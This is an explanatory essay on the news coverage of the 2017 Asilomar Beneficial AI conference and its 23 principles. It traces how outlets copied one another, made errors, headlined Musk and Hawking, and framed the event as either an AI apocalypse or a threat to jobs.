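# News coverage of the 2017 Asilomar AI conference and its 23 principles

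## The conference, the principles and how the news got out

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, published them at the end of January 2017. About three weeks earlier, it had held a closed conference at Asilomar, a seaside conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. In the two weeks after publication, newspapers and technology sites reported the principles as a warning from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, a plan against a machine apocalypse or a code of ethics, while one prominent magazine presented jobs as the real story. Their coverage depended heavily on what FLI chose to release.

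### The meeting and the place

FLI called the event Beneficial AI 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), on FLI's website, gives the programme and the guest list. After a two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants, the main conference ran from a reception on the evening of Thursday 5 January to lunch on Sunday 8 January. Friday's sessions were mostly about the economy. Saturday's covered human-level AI and then superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Sunday morning's covered law, policy and ethics.

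*Making a Difference* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's annual report, puts attendance at 146. The attendees included some of the best-known AI researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind. Economists, lawyers and philosophers also came, as did the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Musk sat on a panel and was one of the event's five sponsors.

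The choice of Asilomar invited comparison with a meeting held there in February 1975, when about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met to decide how work on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) could safely continue. Blue and Hogan (2024) retell the history in *Getting democracy wrong*. In 1972 Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford had proposed putting genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects a common gut bacterium. The proposal alarmed other scientists, and in 1974 a committee under Berg called for a halt to such experiments, and researchers voluntarily complied. Participants in the 1975 meeting worked out the conditions for lifting the halt, chiefly physical and biological barriers to contain new organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned those conditions into guidelines for the research it funded.

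GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, mentioned the precedent in its second paragraph. Wired's report, Metz (2017), in *The AI Threat Isn’t Skynet. It’s the End of the Middle Class*, opened with it. The parallel is looser than it sounds. The geneticists had already stopped work and had to agree on terms for starting again, and a funding agency then gave their terms some force. The AI researchers had stopped nothing, and their list came with no body to enforce it. The 1975 meeting also had a handful of journalists in the room. (The name has since become crowded. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, published a separate set after another conference on the same site.)

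### How 90% came to agree

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers listed the opinions they found in existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, then condensed the list by looking for overlaps. They surveyed the people they had invited and revised the list substantially based on the answers. At Asilomar, small groups reviewed it again and proposed new principles, better wordings and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle. Finally, all the attendees were surveyed on how far they supported each version, and FLI kept a principle only if at least 90% of them supported it.

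*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), an attendee's post on the blog Slate Star Codex dated 6 February, is less solemn. The blogger thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and was amused to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them over lunch. A Harvard philosophy professor kept the discussion clear and orderly at the blogger's table, but a friend reported that people at other tables came close to blows.

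A 90 per cent threshold is hard to reach in such a mixed group, though it also favours wording that few people could object to. FLI doesn't give the turnout for the last survey, but if everyone answered, a principle needed 132 votes and could pass with 14 people against it. The threshold applied to each principle separately, so an attendee could reject several that were still adopted. Anyone who agreed with the published list could sign it, whether or not they had attended the conference. Several reports confused signing the list with voting on the principles.

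The text itself, Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), has three groups:

- **Research issues (1–5).** The aim of research, money for work on making AI beneficial, contact with policy-makers, openness among researchers, and cooperation so that rival teams do not cut corners on safety.
- **Ethics and values (6–18).** Thirteen principles, more than half of the list. They cover safety, explanations when a system causes harm or has a part in a court's decision, the responsibility of designers, privacy, a broad sharing of the benefits, and human control. The last of them opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.
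- **Longer-term issues (19–23).** Caution about assuming any upper limit to what AI can do, planning for catastrophic risks, strict controls on recursive self-improvement (an AI improving its own design, so that each version can build a better one), and superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity.

### Fixing the date

The principles were probably published on Monday 30 January 2017. *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race* (Cuthbertson, 2017), Newsweek's report of the next day, puts the release "on Monday". GeekWire's report is consistent with this, since its reporter placed the conference "this month" and Musk's tweets about the principles "today", so the piece must have gone up on 30 or 31 January.

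FLI's own records give conflicting dates for the release. Its page of principles now carries the date 11 August 2017, and its post on the drafting is dated 18 January (17 January, going by the link in the annual report). FLI told its subscribers about the principles in Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which went out on 2 February. Future of Life Institute's *FLI February, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), dated 7 March, places the release "last month". IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute, likewise wrote of "early February". A news report from the day after the release is stronger evidence than any of these. August cannot be right, since several outlets printed the whole list in the winter, and the January date may only be the day someone at FLI created the post.

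### What a reporter could get hold of

The conference had a confidentiality rule, which FLI called the "FrieNDA". Conn explained that under this rule FLI would post videos and slides only with the speaker's approval. Slate Star Codex mentions a policy against describing who said what, so that nobody had to worry about how their remarks would be "reported" afterwards.

That left little material for anyone writing in the first few days: the list of principles, the Future of Life Institute's account of the drafting, a group photograph, some comments the institute had collected from researchers who had signed, and Musk's tweets. The institute released the conference videos slowly, offering its subscribers a sample of five on 2 February and putting nearly all the videos online by early March. Metz (2017), writing on 10 February, could use several.

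Everything new in Newsweek's report came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The reporter, Cuthbertson, quoted Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist, on the dangers of war, using words that appear in FLI's post on the drafting of the principles. Cuthbertson also quoted a statement emailed by an FLI spokesperson, which matches almost word for word what other outlets were quoting from FLI's web pages.

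Gizmodo and Wired did more reporting. Gizmodo spoke to Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who had attended, and to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. It introduced Aguirre only as a participant, although he had helped to found FLI and was one of the conference's local organisers. For Wired, Metz interviewed Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the economist Andrew McAfee, and wrote a story about jobs. *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* (Stilgoe and Maynard, 2017), an opinion piece in the Guardian, was critical. Maynard appears in the conference's group photograph, so he did not have to rely on a press office to know what had happened.

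### Copies of copies

Most of the other reports are rewrites, put together from FLI's web pages or other outlets' stories without interviews. Gizmodo's article was a common source. PACE Today, an Australian engineering magazine, repeated its signature counts, its word "rulebook" and its list of eight professions, in the same order. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* reproduced Lin's comments under Gizmodo's headline. ScienceAlert described 23 guidelines "to avoid an AI apocalypse" and probably drew on Gizmodo's article too.

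Rappler, in Manila, was more open about its borrowing. It credited Gizmodo for its figure of nearly 2,300 endorsers and Business Insider for the history of FLI, and took its account of the drafting from FLI's website.

Small changes to FLI's text suggest another case of one outlet copying from another. Grebey's *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I.*, in Inverse, changed "AI" to "A.I." throughout and dropped an apostrophe from principle 12. BrainStation's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk Endorse List of Principles* (2017), published in the magazine Techvibes on 3 February, has both changes and part of the same quotation from FLI. If Techvibes did the copying, Inverse had published by then, and Gizmodo most likely had too, since it counted fewer AI and robotics researchers among the signatories (880) than Inverse did (892).

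### Mistakes

The most visible error is Business Insider's misspelling of the name. Its report, *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk backed 23 principles*, called them the "Asimolar" principles. It also credited them to the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford, instead of FLI, although the founders and advisers it listed were FLI's. The full text survives in a copy on a British steel band's blog. The misspelling was certainly in the original, because FLI's annual report links to the article and the link's address contains "asimolar". The copy is the only evidence that the original named the wrong institute. Rappler cited the same article but named the right institute, so either Rappler corrected the mistake or Business Insider had already done so.

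Tech Monitor also misspelled Asilomar as "Asimolar" and cited the same two warnings from 2014, one by Hawking and one by Musk, though it did credit FLI. Copying is much more likely than two writers making the same mistake independently.

The Irish Times' *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk endorse new AI code* placed the conference at "the Future of Life Institute in Boston", about 2,700 miles from Asilomar, probably because FLI was based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as Metz (2018) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. Futurism's *World's Top Experts Have Created a "Law of Robotics"* said the meeting lasted a week, which is closer to correct if the workshop is included. Gizmodo's article was otherwise careful, but near the end it referred to "these 32 principles" instead of 23.

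Other errors are more substantive. GeekWire opened with a requirement that human authorities be able to audit how an AI platform works, but principle 8 applies this only to systems involved in judicial decisions (the article quotes it correctly further down). New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* described "hundreds of AI and robotics researchers" converging to compile the list, which confuses the people who signed it with the far smaller number who drafted it. Blue and Hogan repeated the confusion in an academic journal seven years later, writing that the conference had over 1,000 participants.

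### How much coverage there was

Nobody seems to have counted the articles on the principles. In its annual report, the Future of Life Institute counted 550 articles worldwide that mentioned it during 2017, and 100 about *Slaughterbots*, its short film on autonomous weapons from that November, but it gave no separate figure for the principles. If the 550 include the *Slaughterbots* articles, the remaining 450 also include coverage of the institute's campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, an award for a Soviet naval officer and a bestselling book by its president, Max Tegmark, so the number on the principles must be well below 450.

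The sixteen reports below are a hand-collected sample. All are in English, and the sample is skewed towards reports that are still online, so the proportions in it are weak evidence about the coverage as a whole. Besides the reports already discussed, it includes Nature World News (2017) and the Indian Express column *AI Rules* (Mohan, 2017). "Frame" means the angle a report gives the event through its headline, opening and omissions. Some dates are inferred from the text, signature counts or borrowed material.

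| Date (2017) | Outlet | Headline, or opening | Frame | Own interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 31 January | GeekWire | Opening: "just plain geniuses" sign cautionary principles | Famous names urge caution | No |
| 31 January | Newsweek, Cuthbertson | "Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race" | Musk and Hawking | No; emailed statement |
| About 1 February | Business Insider | *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk backed 23 principles* | Musk and Hawking | No |
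| 1 February | The Guardian, Stilgoe and Maynard | "It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI" | Ethics, critically | Opinion; one author attended |
| By 3 February | Gizmodo | "These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse" | Apocalypse | Yes: Aguirre, Lin |
| By 3 February | Inverse, Grebey | "Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I." | Musk and Hawking; apocalypse | No |
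| 2 February | Nature World News | Opening: Musk and Hawking want a guideline "to avoid chaos" | Musk and Hawking | None found |
| 3 February | Techvibes, BrainStation | "Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk … Prevent Artificial Intelligence from Destroying Us All" | Musk and Hawking; apocalypse | No |
| 5 February | Indian Express, Mohan | "AI Rules: From Three to Twenty Three" | Code of ethics | Opinion column |
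| 10 February | Wired, Metz | "The AI Threat Isn't Skynet. It's the End of the Middle Class" | Jobs | Yes: Etzioni, McAfee |
| After Gizmodo | Rappler | Opening: how to stop AI going rogue "like Skynet" | Apocalypse | No |
| Not established | ScienceAlert | "Experts have come up with 23 guidelines to avoid an AI apocalypse" | Apocalypse | None found |
| Not established | Futurism | "World's Top Experts Have Created a 'Law of Robotics'" | Code of ethics | No |
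| Not established | New Atlas | "Move over Asimov: 23 principles to make AI safe and ethical" | Code of ethics | No |
| Not established | The Irish Times | "Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk endorse new AI code" | Musk and Hawking; code | No |
| Not established | Tech Monitor | Opening: Hawking and Musk endorse principles to guide AI | Musk and Hawking | No |

In its annual report for that year, FLI named four outlets that had covered the principles: Inverse, Newsweek, Business Insider and The Guardian. The first three had done no interviews of their own, and The Guardian had published a critique. Gizmodo appears in the report only in a general list of media that had mentioned FLI, and Wired does not appear.

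## Musk and Hawking as the story

Five of the sixteen reports had both Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in the headline, but none of the five included a new statement from either man. Cuthbertson's Newsweek report named Hawking in the opening sentence and did not mention him again. It later repeated an old remark by Musk that Google was the "only one" that worried him in the development of advanced AI. Grebey's Inverse report mentioned the pair twice, each time as the best-known people on a long list. BrainStation's Techvibes report called them "science legend" and "tech icon" before turning to the principles. The Irish Times listed them first among five endorsers, ahead of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun.

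Only Business Insider gave readers a reason to care what Musk and Hawking thought. It accurately reported that in 2014 Musk had called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes", and that in December of that year Hawking had said it could end humanity. Both warnings were more than two years old by the time of the conference. Musk's came in a tweet of 2 August 2014 recommending Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Metz reprinted the tweet in the New York Times in 2018.

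### Musk's tweets

Musk did say something new on the day of the release, but on another subject. GeekWire reported that he ended a series of tweets about the principles by endorsing AI tools built into devices that connect to the human brain. Its reporter made this the headline of a personal blog post dated 30 January, *Should we hook up AI to our brains?* (Boyle, 2017), which also establishes the date of the GeekWire story. CNBC took the same angle. In an extract in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Thinks We Will Have To Use AI This Way* (2017), Musk tells a commenter that using AI to augment human abilities was "critical to the future of humanity". He had also hinted at an announcement "next month" about such a device, which he had called a neural lace.

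GeekWire pointed out that no principle mentions brain implants, but the tweets did match what Musk had told the conference. Metz reported that at the end of Saturday's panel on superintelligence, someone asked Musk how society could best live alongside it, and he answered that people needed a direct connection between their brains and their machines. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a company backed by $100 million, to build one. Readers of GeekWire and CNBC therefore got a fair idea of Musk's opinions and early notice of his next business, but the conference had not agreed on either.

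### The case for leading with the names

There is still a decent case for those headlines, since both men signed the principles. Musk also helped pay for the conference, attended it and spoke on a panel, yet none of the five reports mentioned that he was there. The three attendees Business Insider named were Hassabis, LeCun and Bostrom.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also used Musk's and Hawking's names. In the *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter*, Kumar (2018) wrote that over 1,200 AI researchers and 2,500 others had signed, "including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking". The newsletter then listed three news outlets, all of which had named both men in their headlines. When FLI offered its subscribers a video of the superintelligence panel, it listed Musk first of the nine speakers, although he was third in the conference programme. The video had over 300,000 views by the end of the year, according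 to FLI's annual report. Musk's presence can't account for all of those views, since Bostrom, Kurzweil and the podcaster Sam Harris were also on the panel.

It is harder to tell whether Musk's and Hawking's names led people to read the principles. Business Insider and Inverse printed all 23 below their headlines, so readers drawn by Hawking's name could also read the rule on AI in the courts. Techvibes printed six, and The Irish Times paraphrased three. The story drew 110 comments on Slashdot, but commenters barely discussed the principles. They argued about marketing software, Tesla's self-driving cars and the novels of Iain M. Banks, where the neural lace comes from.

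### Two signatures out of 2,337

The number of signatories rose quickly in the first week, which is why reports only days apart gave very different figures.

| Date | Source | AI and robotics researchers | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2017 | GeekWire | not given | not given | over 800 |
| 31 January 2017 | Cuthbertson, Newsweek | over 700 | not given | not given |
| By 3 February 2017 | Grebey, Inverse | 892 | 1,445 | 2,337 |
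| End of 2017 | Future of Life Institute, annual report | 1,273 | not given | not given |
| 18 January 2018 | Kumar | over 1,200 | 2,500 | over 3,700 |

By Inverse's count, Musk and Hawking made up less than 0.1% of the people who had signed. Grebey also counted them among the 1,445 others rather than the AI and robotics researchers. The article called these others "experts", but anyone could sign, and FLI described the signatories as researchers and "concerned citizens".

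The figures lend some support to the idea that publicity attracted signatories. *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), a post by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose founders took part, gives a total of over 1,500 signatories on 31 January. If Newsweek's count of researchers dates from the same day, researchers were then about half of the signatories. They were 38% when Inverse counted them and about a third a year later. Their share would be expected to fall if news coverage was bringing in general readers, but Musk's tweets or FLI's own mailing list could equally explain the fall, and the counts can't separate these causes. Publicity seems to have mattered less to the researchers, since about 70% of those who signed in 2017 had already done so by the time of Inverse's count.

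Hawking only signed the principles. He was almost certainly not at Asilomar, so he would have had no vote in the attendees' final survey. Conn's conference page names the people in the group photograph and sixteen other attendees who missed the photograph, including Musk. Hawking is on neither list, and he isn't in the programme. One person in the photograph is labelled with a question mark, but FLI would very likely have recognised Hawking. GeekWire's readers could easily have thought he attended, because it wrote that the conference focused on concerns "voiced by luminaries ranging from" Hawking to Musk.

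LeCun's signature was arguably bigger news than Musk's or Hawking's. In November 2014, as Metz later revealed, LeCun was one of a group from Facebook who tried to persuade Musk, over dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house, that his fears about AI were wrong. Just over two years later, LeCun signed the same list as Musk, including the principles on catastrophic risk and superintelligence. No reporter in 2017 could have known about the dinner. But Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thought signatures like LeCun's were the achievement, and stressed in the institute's annual report that "a veritable who's who of leading AI researchers" had signed a text that openly mentioned superintelligence and existential risk.

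### Advisers and a donor

Musk and Hawking both had ties to FLI, so the words "endorsed" and "backed" are misleading when they suggest outsiders who read a document and approved it. CBS News' *Hawking, Musk*, a report on an open letter that FLI published in 2015, noted that both men were scientific advisers to FLI and that Musk had donated $10 million to it that January. By comparison, FLI spent $2 million in all of 2017. Hawking had also co-written a newspaper article on the risks of AI with Tegmark in May 2014.

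Musk and Hawking had signed FLI's texts before, so their support for the principles in January 2017 was not surprising. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists both among the signatories of FLI's January 2015 letter and describes them as advisers to the Cambridge centre. In July 2015 they also signed FLI's letter against autonomous weapons.

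None of the seven reports with a full text to check mentioned both the advisory roles and the donation:

- **The donation only:** GeekWire.
- **The advisory roles only:** Business Insider and Futurism.
- **Neither:** Newsweek, Inverse, Techvibes and The Irish Times.

The Irish Times described it as curious that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt had signed, and added that another actor, Alan Alda, was on FLI's scientific advisory board. It didn't mention that Musk and Hawking, the two men in its headline, sat on the same board. CNBC disclosed a tie but called Musk a "board member", which suggests he was a director. Fortune (2018), reporting on a later FLI pledge, wrote that FLI's "board" included Musk, Bostrom, Alda and Morgan Freeman, all of whom were scientific advisers. None of the seven reports mentioned that Musk had sponsored the conference.

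These ties don't make the endorsements insincere. Musk was calling AI dangerous in August 2014, months before he gave FLI any money, so his conviction probably came first. But an adviser's signature on an organisation's own document is weak evidence that outsiders find it convincing. News outlets could have disclosed the ties in one sentence, as CBS had.

### Newsweek's arms race

Newsweek's headline went beyond endorsement: "Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race". Cuthbertson quoted neither man giving such a warning. Only Stefano Ermon talked about war in the article, saying he was "not a fan" of it and thought it "could be extremely dangerous". Cuthbertson noted that Ermon had signed the principles. All three men had ties to FLI. Musk and Hawking were advisers, and Ermon was a grant winner, according to Conn's programme. Ermon was also one of nine researchers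 whom FLI had interviewed about the principles.

Newsweek had some basis for reporting that Musk and Hawking were warning about an AI arms race. The Future of Life Institute gave principle 18 the heading "AI Arms Race", and anyone who signed the list had agreed that such a race was a bad idea. But the principle under that heading is narrower: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It is also only one of the 23 principles Musk and Hawking endorsed, which cover other subjects such as data privacy.

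The article then moved to a different race. Musk's remark about Google and Bostrom's comment that Google was leading the race to create human-level AI are about competition between developers, the subject of principle 5, on cutting corners on safety. The difference matters because laboratories can follow principle 5 by working together, whereas avoiding an arms race in weapons depends largely on governments and their armed forces. Cuthbertson wrote that Musk and Bostrom would be pleased to see Hassabis, the founder of Google's DeepMind, on the list. That makes sense as a point about developers, but under that headline a reader could easily take it as a point about weapons.

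Musk and Hawking had warned of an arms race in 2015, when both signed FLI's letter on autonomous weapons. The letter predicted a global arms race if any major military power pressed ahead with such weapons. Shandrow (2015) reported on it for Entrepreneur under the headline *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn That AI Military Robots Could Ignite the Next Global Arms Race*, which is very close to the one Newsweek used eighteen months later. Whoever wrote Newsweek's headline may have remembered the earlier story. Cuthbertson mentioned FLI's earlier letters, including the one on autonomous weapons, but didn't say that Musk and Hawking had signed them. Newsweek did quote Musk on the dangers of AI in a separate report from the World Government Summit, but the "dangerous situation" he described was an AI much smarter than the smartest human.

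### Famous commentators in AI news

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) examines how public warnings by prestigious people shaped the view of AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. Galanos calls these people "expanding experts" because their expertise in their own field is beyond doubt but their knowledge of AI is questionable. The study follows their statements in the press and traces the effect on policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. It finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

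Hawking, a physicist, fits the description well. Musk fits it less well because he had helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015. The larger difference is that experts took part in Asilomar. They drafted the principles and hundreds of them signed, but reporters and editors left them out of the headlines. Galanos sensibly recommends bringing AI experts into policymaking, but that would not have changed these five headlines.

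*An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen's 2018 Reuters Institute study of the British press, suggests a simpler explanation, that reporters write about whatever someone announces. It analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream outlets. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and that industry sources outnumbered academic ones by almost two to one. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, a lot for one person, though the figure counts even brief references. The Asilomar stories also depended on an announcement, but it came from a non-profit. They fit the pattern less well in tone. A later Reuters Institute article, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes AI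 coverage as industry-led and generally positive, whereas "warn of artificial intelligence arms race" is clearly negative.

There is little evidence from the past two years. *Dream machine* (2026) ranks public figures by how many news articles about AI and the creative industries mention them. Sam Altman of OpenAI comes first with 32, followed by Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress, with 30. Taylor Swift has 18, while the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Demis Hassabis have four each. Musk is not among the 36 names that appear in three or more articles. Fame still seems to count for more than research in this coverage, but singers and actors have a direct stake in what AI does to their work, so their prominence is easier to justify than Hawking's was in 2017. The ranking should also be read with some caution, because a note beneath it names Leonardo DiCaprio as one of the three most-cited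 opponents of generative AI in performance, but he isn't in the ranking. There seems to be no comparable count for general news since the 2018 study.

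## Whether the danger was runaway machines or lost jobs

Reporters used danger as well as famous names to make the 23 principles interesting, but they disagreed about which danger the researchers at Asilomar had in mind. Several outlets presented the list as protection against machines that might turn on people. Wired told its readers to worry about losing jobs instead.

### The apocalypse headlines

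Gizmodo and ScienceAlert put "AI apocalypse" in their headlines. Grebey's subheading in Inverse was "Follow these guidelines and maybe artificial intelligence won't kill us all", and Techvibes wrote of principles to stop AI "from Destroying Us All". Much of the imagery came from science fiction. Grebey opened with *The Terminator* and closed with Skynet, the military computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the films. Gizmodo used a picture of Anthony Hopkins in *Westworld*.

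Most of this was joking. BrainStation's article said that robots destroying humans "does not sound like a fun way to spend a weekend", and ScienceAlert hoped that "the robots are listening". It's hard to believe the writers were frightened. But the jokes took the place of an explanation, since neither these two articles nor Grebey's described how an AI might harm anyone. Techvibes printed six principles, only one of them from the longer-term group, and left out principles 21 and 22, on existential risk and self-improving AI, which are the closest to its headline.

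Gizmodo explained the danger with the example of an AI that has learned that making paperclips is good and turns the whole planet into paperclips. Patrick Lin, the philosopher it interviewed, worried that people might align an AI perfectly with the wrong values. He had heard a lot of talk at Asilomar about aligning AI with human values, but little about what those values are.

The article was also much calmer than its headline. Its list of common fears began with "AI replacing human workers". Anthony Aguirre told Gizmodo that "no current AI system is going to 'go rogue' and be dangerous", and that people needed to know this. He wanted clear forecasts without "press, industry or research hype". He was talking about the systems of early 2017, and added that it would be "utterly naive" to expect the world to stay the same once AIs matched the smartest humans. Near the end, Gizmodo wrote that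 the principles would probably not protect people from an AI apocalypse.

Gizmodo made one principle sound more alarming than the original. Principle 19 was a caution against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because experts don't agree on them. Gizmodo presented it as a warning never to underestimate "the power of artificial superintelligence", which shifted the emphasis from uncertainty to AI's power. ScienceAlert reprinted Aguirre's reassurance, but only near the end of an article that opened by asking if robots could "overthrow us".

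### Who said "robot apocalypse"

"Robot apocalypse" would sum up these headlines well, but no outlet seems to have used the phrase about Asilomar. It came up at another event that FLI hosted, a panel on AI ethics and education in San Francisco. According to the University of Michigan's *Preventing the AI-pocalypse* (2017), dated 8 February, Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the university, told the audience, "This is not the robot apocalypse." He explained that people give a robot a goal, and the robot then makes many smaller decisions by itself to reach it. Problems arise because programmers can't foresee all of those decisions.

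Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, made nearly the same point in the Future of Life Institute's post on the drafting of the principles. Robots won't try to "revolt against humanity", she said, but will optimise whatever people tell them to do. Kuipers and Dragan were worried about machines that follow badly chosen instructions, rather than machines that rebel as they do in the films. ScienceAlert's opening didn't suggest this danger, which calls for more careful work on goals, the subject of principle 10.

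Like reporters, one attendee drew on the Terminator films, telling the Future of Life Institute that if Skynet wanted to travel back in time and damage AI safety, it "might want to hit Asilomar in January 2017".

*Former U.S. CTO* (Shen, 2017), a Fortune article from November 2017, reported that Megan Smith, a former US chief technology officer, hoped to avoid "the robot apocalypse" that Hawking, Musk "and everybody are talking about". The phrase also appeared in the headline. Smith was speaking at a Fortune conference, and the article had nothing to do with Asilomar. She proposed bringing a wider range of people into building AI, and she wasn't sure that Hawking and Musk were right.

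### Wired's case for jobs

Metz granted in Wired that the researchers had discussed a superintelligence escaping human control, but wrote that they were "also concerned with more immediate matters", which took up the rest of his report. He began with US manufacturing jobs, whose number peaked in 1979 and has fallen since, while output has kept growing because machines do more of the work. On the first day of the conference, Andrew McAfee of MIT presented new figures showing that the creation of middle-class jobs had fallen sharply since the 1980s, so most new jobs were either very badly or very well paid. McAfee said that "people are going to rise up well before the machines do" if the trends continued.

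McAfee was still fairly hopeful. He thought better education, more research and more new businesses could reverse the trends, as economies had adapted to new technology before. Then AI researchers told him in the hallways that he was "low-balling" it, and that AI would destroy more jobs, and sooner, than he expected. This is the most newsworthy part of the report because the warning came from people building the technology. But McAfee is the only source for these conversations, and he named none of the researchers. He spoke of "several" people, while Metz wrote "so many of the researchers" when summarizing the conversations.

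Metz's report was one-sided on universal basic income, a regular government payment that he described as going to anyone left out of the workforce. He wrote that many thinkers were considering it, but he quoted two opponents and no supporters. McAfee believed that it would remove the incentive to start the businesses that create new jobs. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute said that it "doesn't give people dignity or protect them from boredom and vice". At least one attendee was in favour. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, spoke of the need for "guaranteed healthcare, education and basic income" in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*.

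The blog Slate Star Codex independently reported that most of the economists at Asilomar thought technological unemployment was "real, important, and happening already". A few cited a new paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which estimated that each additional robot in the US cut employment by about seven workers, and that one new robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 1.2 to 1.6 per cent. Because economists who go to AI conferences might be a biased sample, the blogger also checked a standing panel of prominent economists, who were uncertain but leaned the same way.

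One economist at the conference used the history of the horse to answer the common argument that AI won't reduce employment because earlier machines created as many jobs as they destroyed. The number of horses grew after the stirrup made them more useful, and grew again with the railway, even though trains replaced them on long journeys. The car then reduced their number. Past inventions may have been like the stirrup for human workers, and AI could still be like the car. The analogy shows that a new invention can break the earlier pattern, but it gives no reason to think AI will.

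Metz's argument about causes was weaker. He blamed technology and ruled out immigration, offshoring, taxes and regulation. But the summary of Acemoglu's paper treats imports from China as a separate influence, so the paper is evidence for the more modest claim that robots matter as well as trade. McAfee also told Metz that anyone who made confident predictions about AI was "either kidding you or kidding themselves", which is hard to reconcile with the article's headline announcing the end of the middle class.

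### Checking the programme and the principles

The conference programme supports Wired's account. According to Conn, economics had a three-hour afternoon session, as long as the one on superintelligence. The economics session was about how to grow prosperity through automation "without leaving people lacking income or purpose", and McAfee shared a panel with the economist Jeffrey Sachs, Eric Schmidt of Google and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. Advanced AI probably had more time overall, since it also took up Saturday morning and several panels at the workshop beforehand, but jobs were clearly one of the main topics.

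The principles give Wired much less support. Only five of the 23 are in the longer-term group, but these are explicit about existential risk and superintelligence. The closest to a principle on jobs is number 15, which calls for sharing the prosperity from AI broadly. Principle 2, on research funding, also includes a question about maintaining "people's resources and purpose" as automation spreads. The words "job", "worker" and "unemployment" don't appear in the list.

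Metz didn't mention principle 15, which would have supported his argument. Although he rejected the idea that the meeting was about an AI apocalypse, his Wired report described the guidelines as a whole as an attempt to prevent a superintelligence from escaping control, which ignores most of them.

The Future of Life Institute cared most about the longer-term principles. In its annual report, Max Tegmark wrote that the institute's 2015 open letter "merely spoke in vague terms" about keeping AI beneficial, while the Asilomar principles had "real teeth" because they named self-improvement, superintelligence and existential risk. He called AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks the most controversial topic and "ultimately most important". Slate Star Codex suggested, half-seriously, that the conference included economics partly as cover, so that researchers could tell their friends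 they were going to hear about unemployment and had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they "happened to be in the area".

Tegmark had an obvious interest in describing the meeting as a success for his own subject, but his view still counts in favour of the apocalypse headlines. They focused on what was new in the document, even if they exaggerated its share of the text and depicted the wrong kind of danger, one taken from films.

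### Metz's second account

Sixteen months after the Wired report, Metz described the same meeting in the New York Times, this time without mentioning jobs or McAfee. He focused on Musk, whom the Wired report never named. The main scene was Saturday's panel on superintelligence, where a moderator asked all nine speakers whether it was possible. The speakers before Musk said yes. Musk said "No" and got a laugh, because everyone knew he didn't mean it. He later told the audience that the world was heading for "either superintelligence or civilization ending".

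Etzioni takes the same position in both accounts. In Wired he called discussions of superintelligence "a distraction from what's real". The Times quoted him at an Amazon conference in March 2018, where he said that worrying about it now was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists, and that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers. This is harder to accept given that the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Bart Selman and Demis Hassabis were among the panelists who said superintelligence was possible, although someone can think it possible without thinking it urgent.

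The two articles don't contradict each other. Metz wrote the first soon after Donald Trump had taken office promising to bring back factory jobs, and the second was about a quarrel between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Each covered the day of the conference that suited its subject. But a reader who knew only one of them would have a lopsided idea of what happened at Asilomar.

### How much fear there is in AI news

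Both angles fitted trends already under way. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), a study of 30 years of New York Times coverage, found that worries about losing control of AI and about its effect on work had both grown in recent years, as had hopes for AI in healthcare and education.

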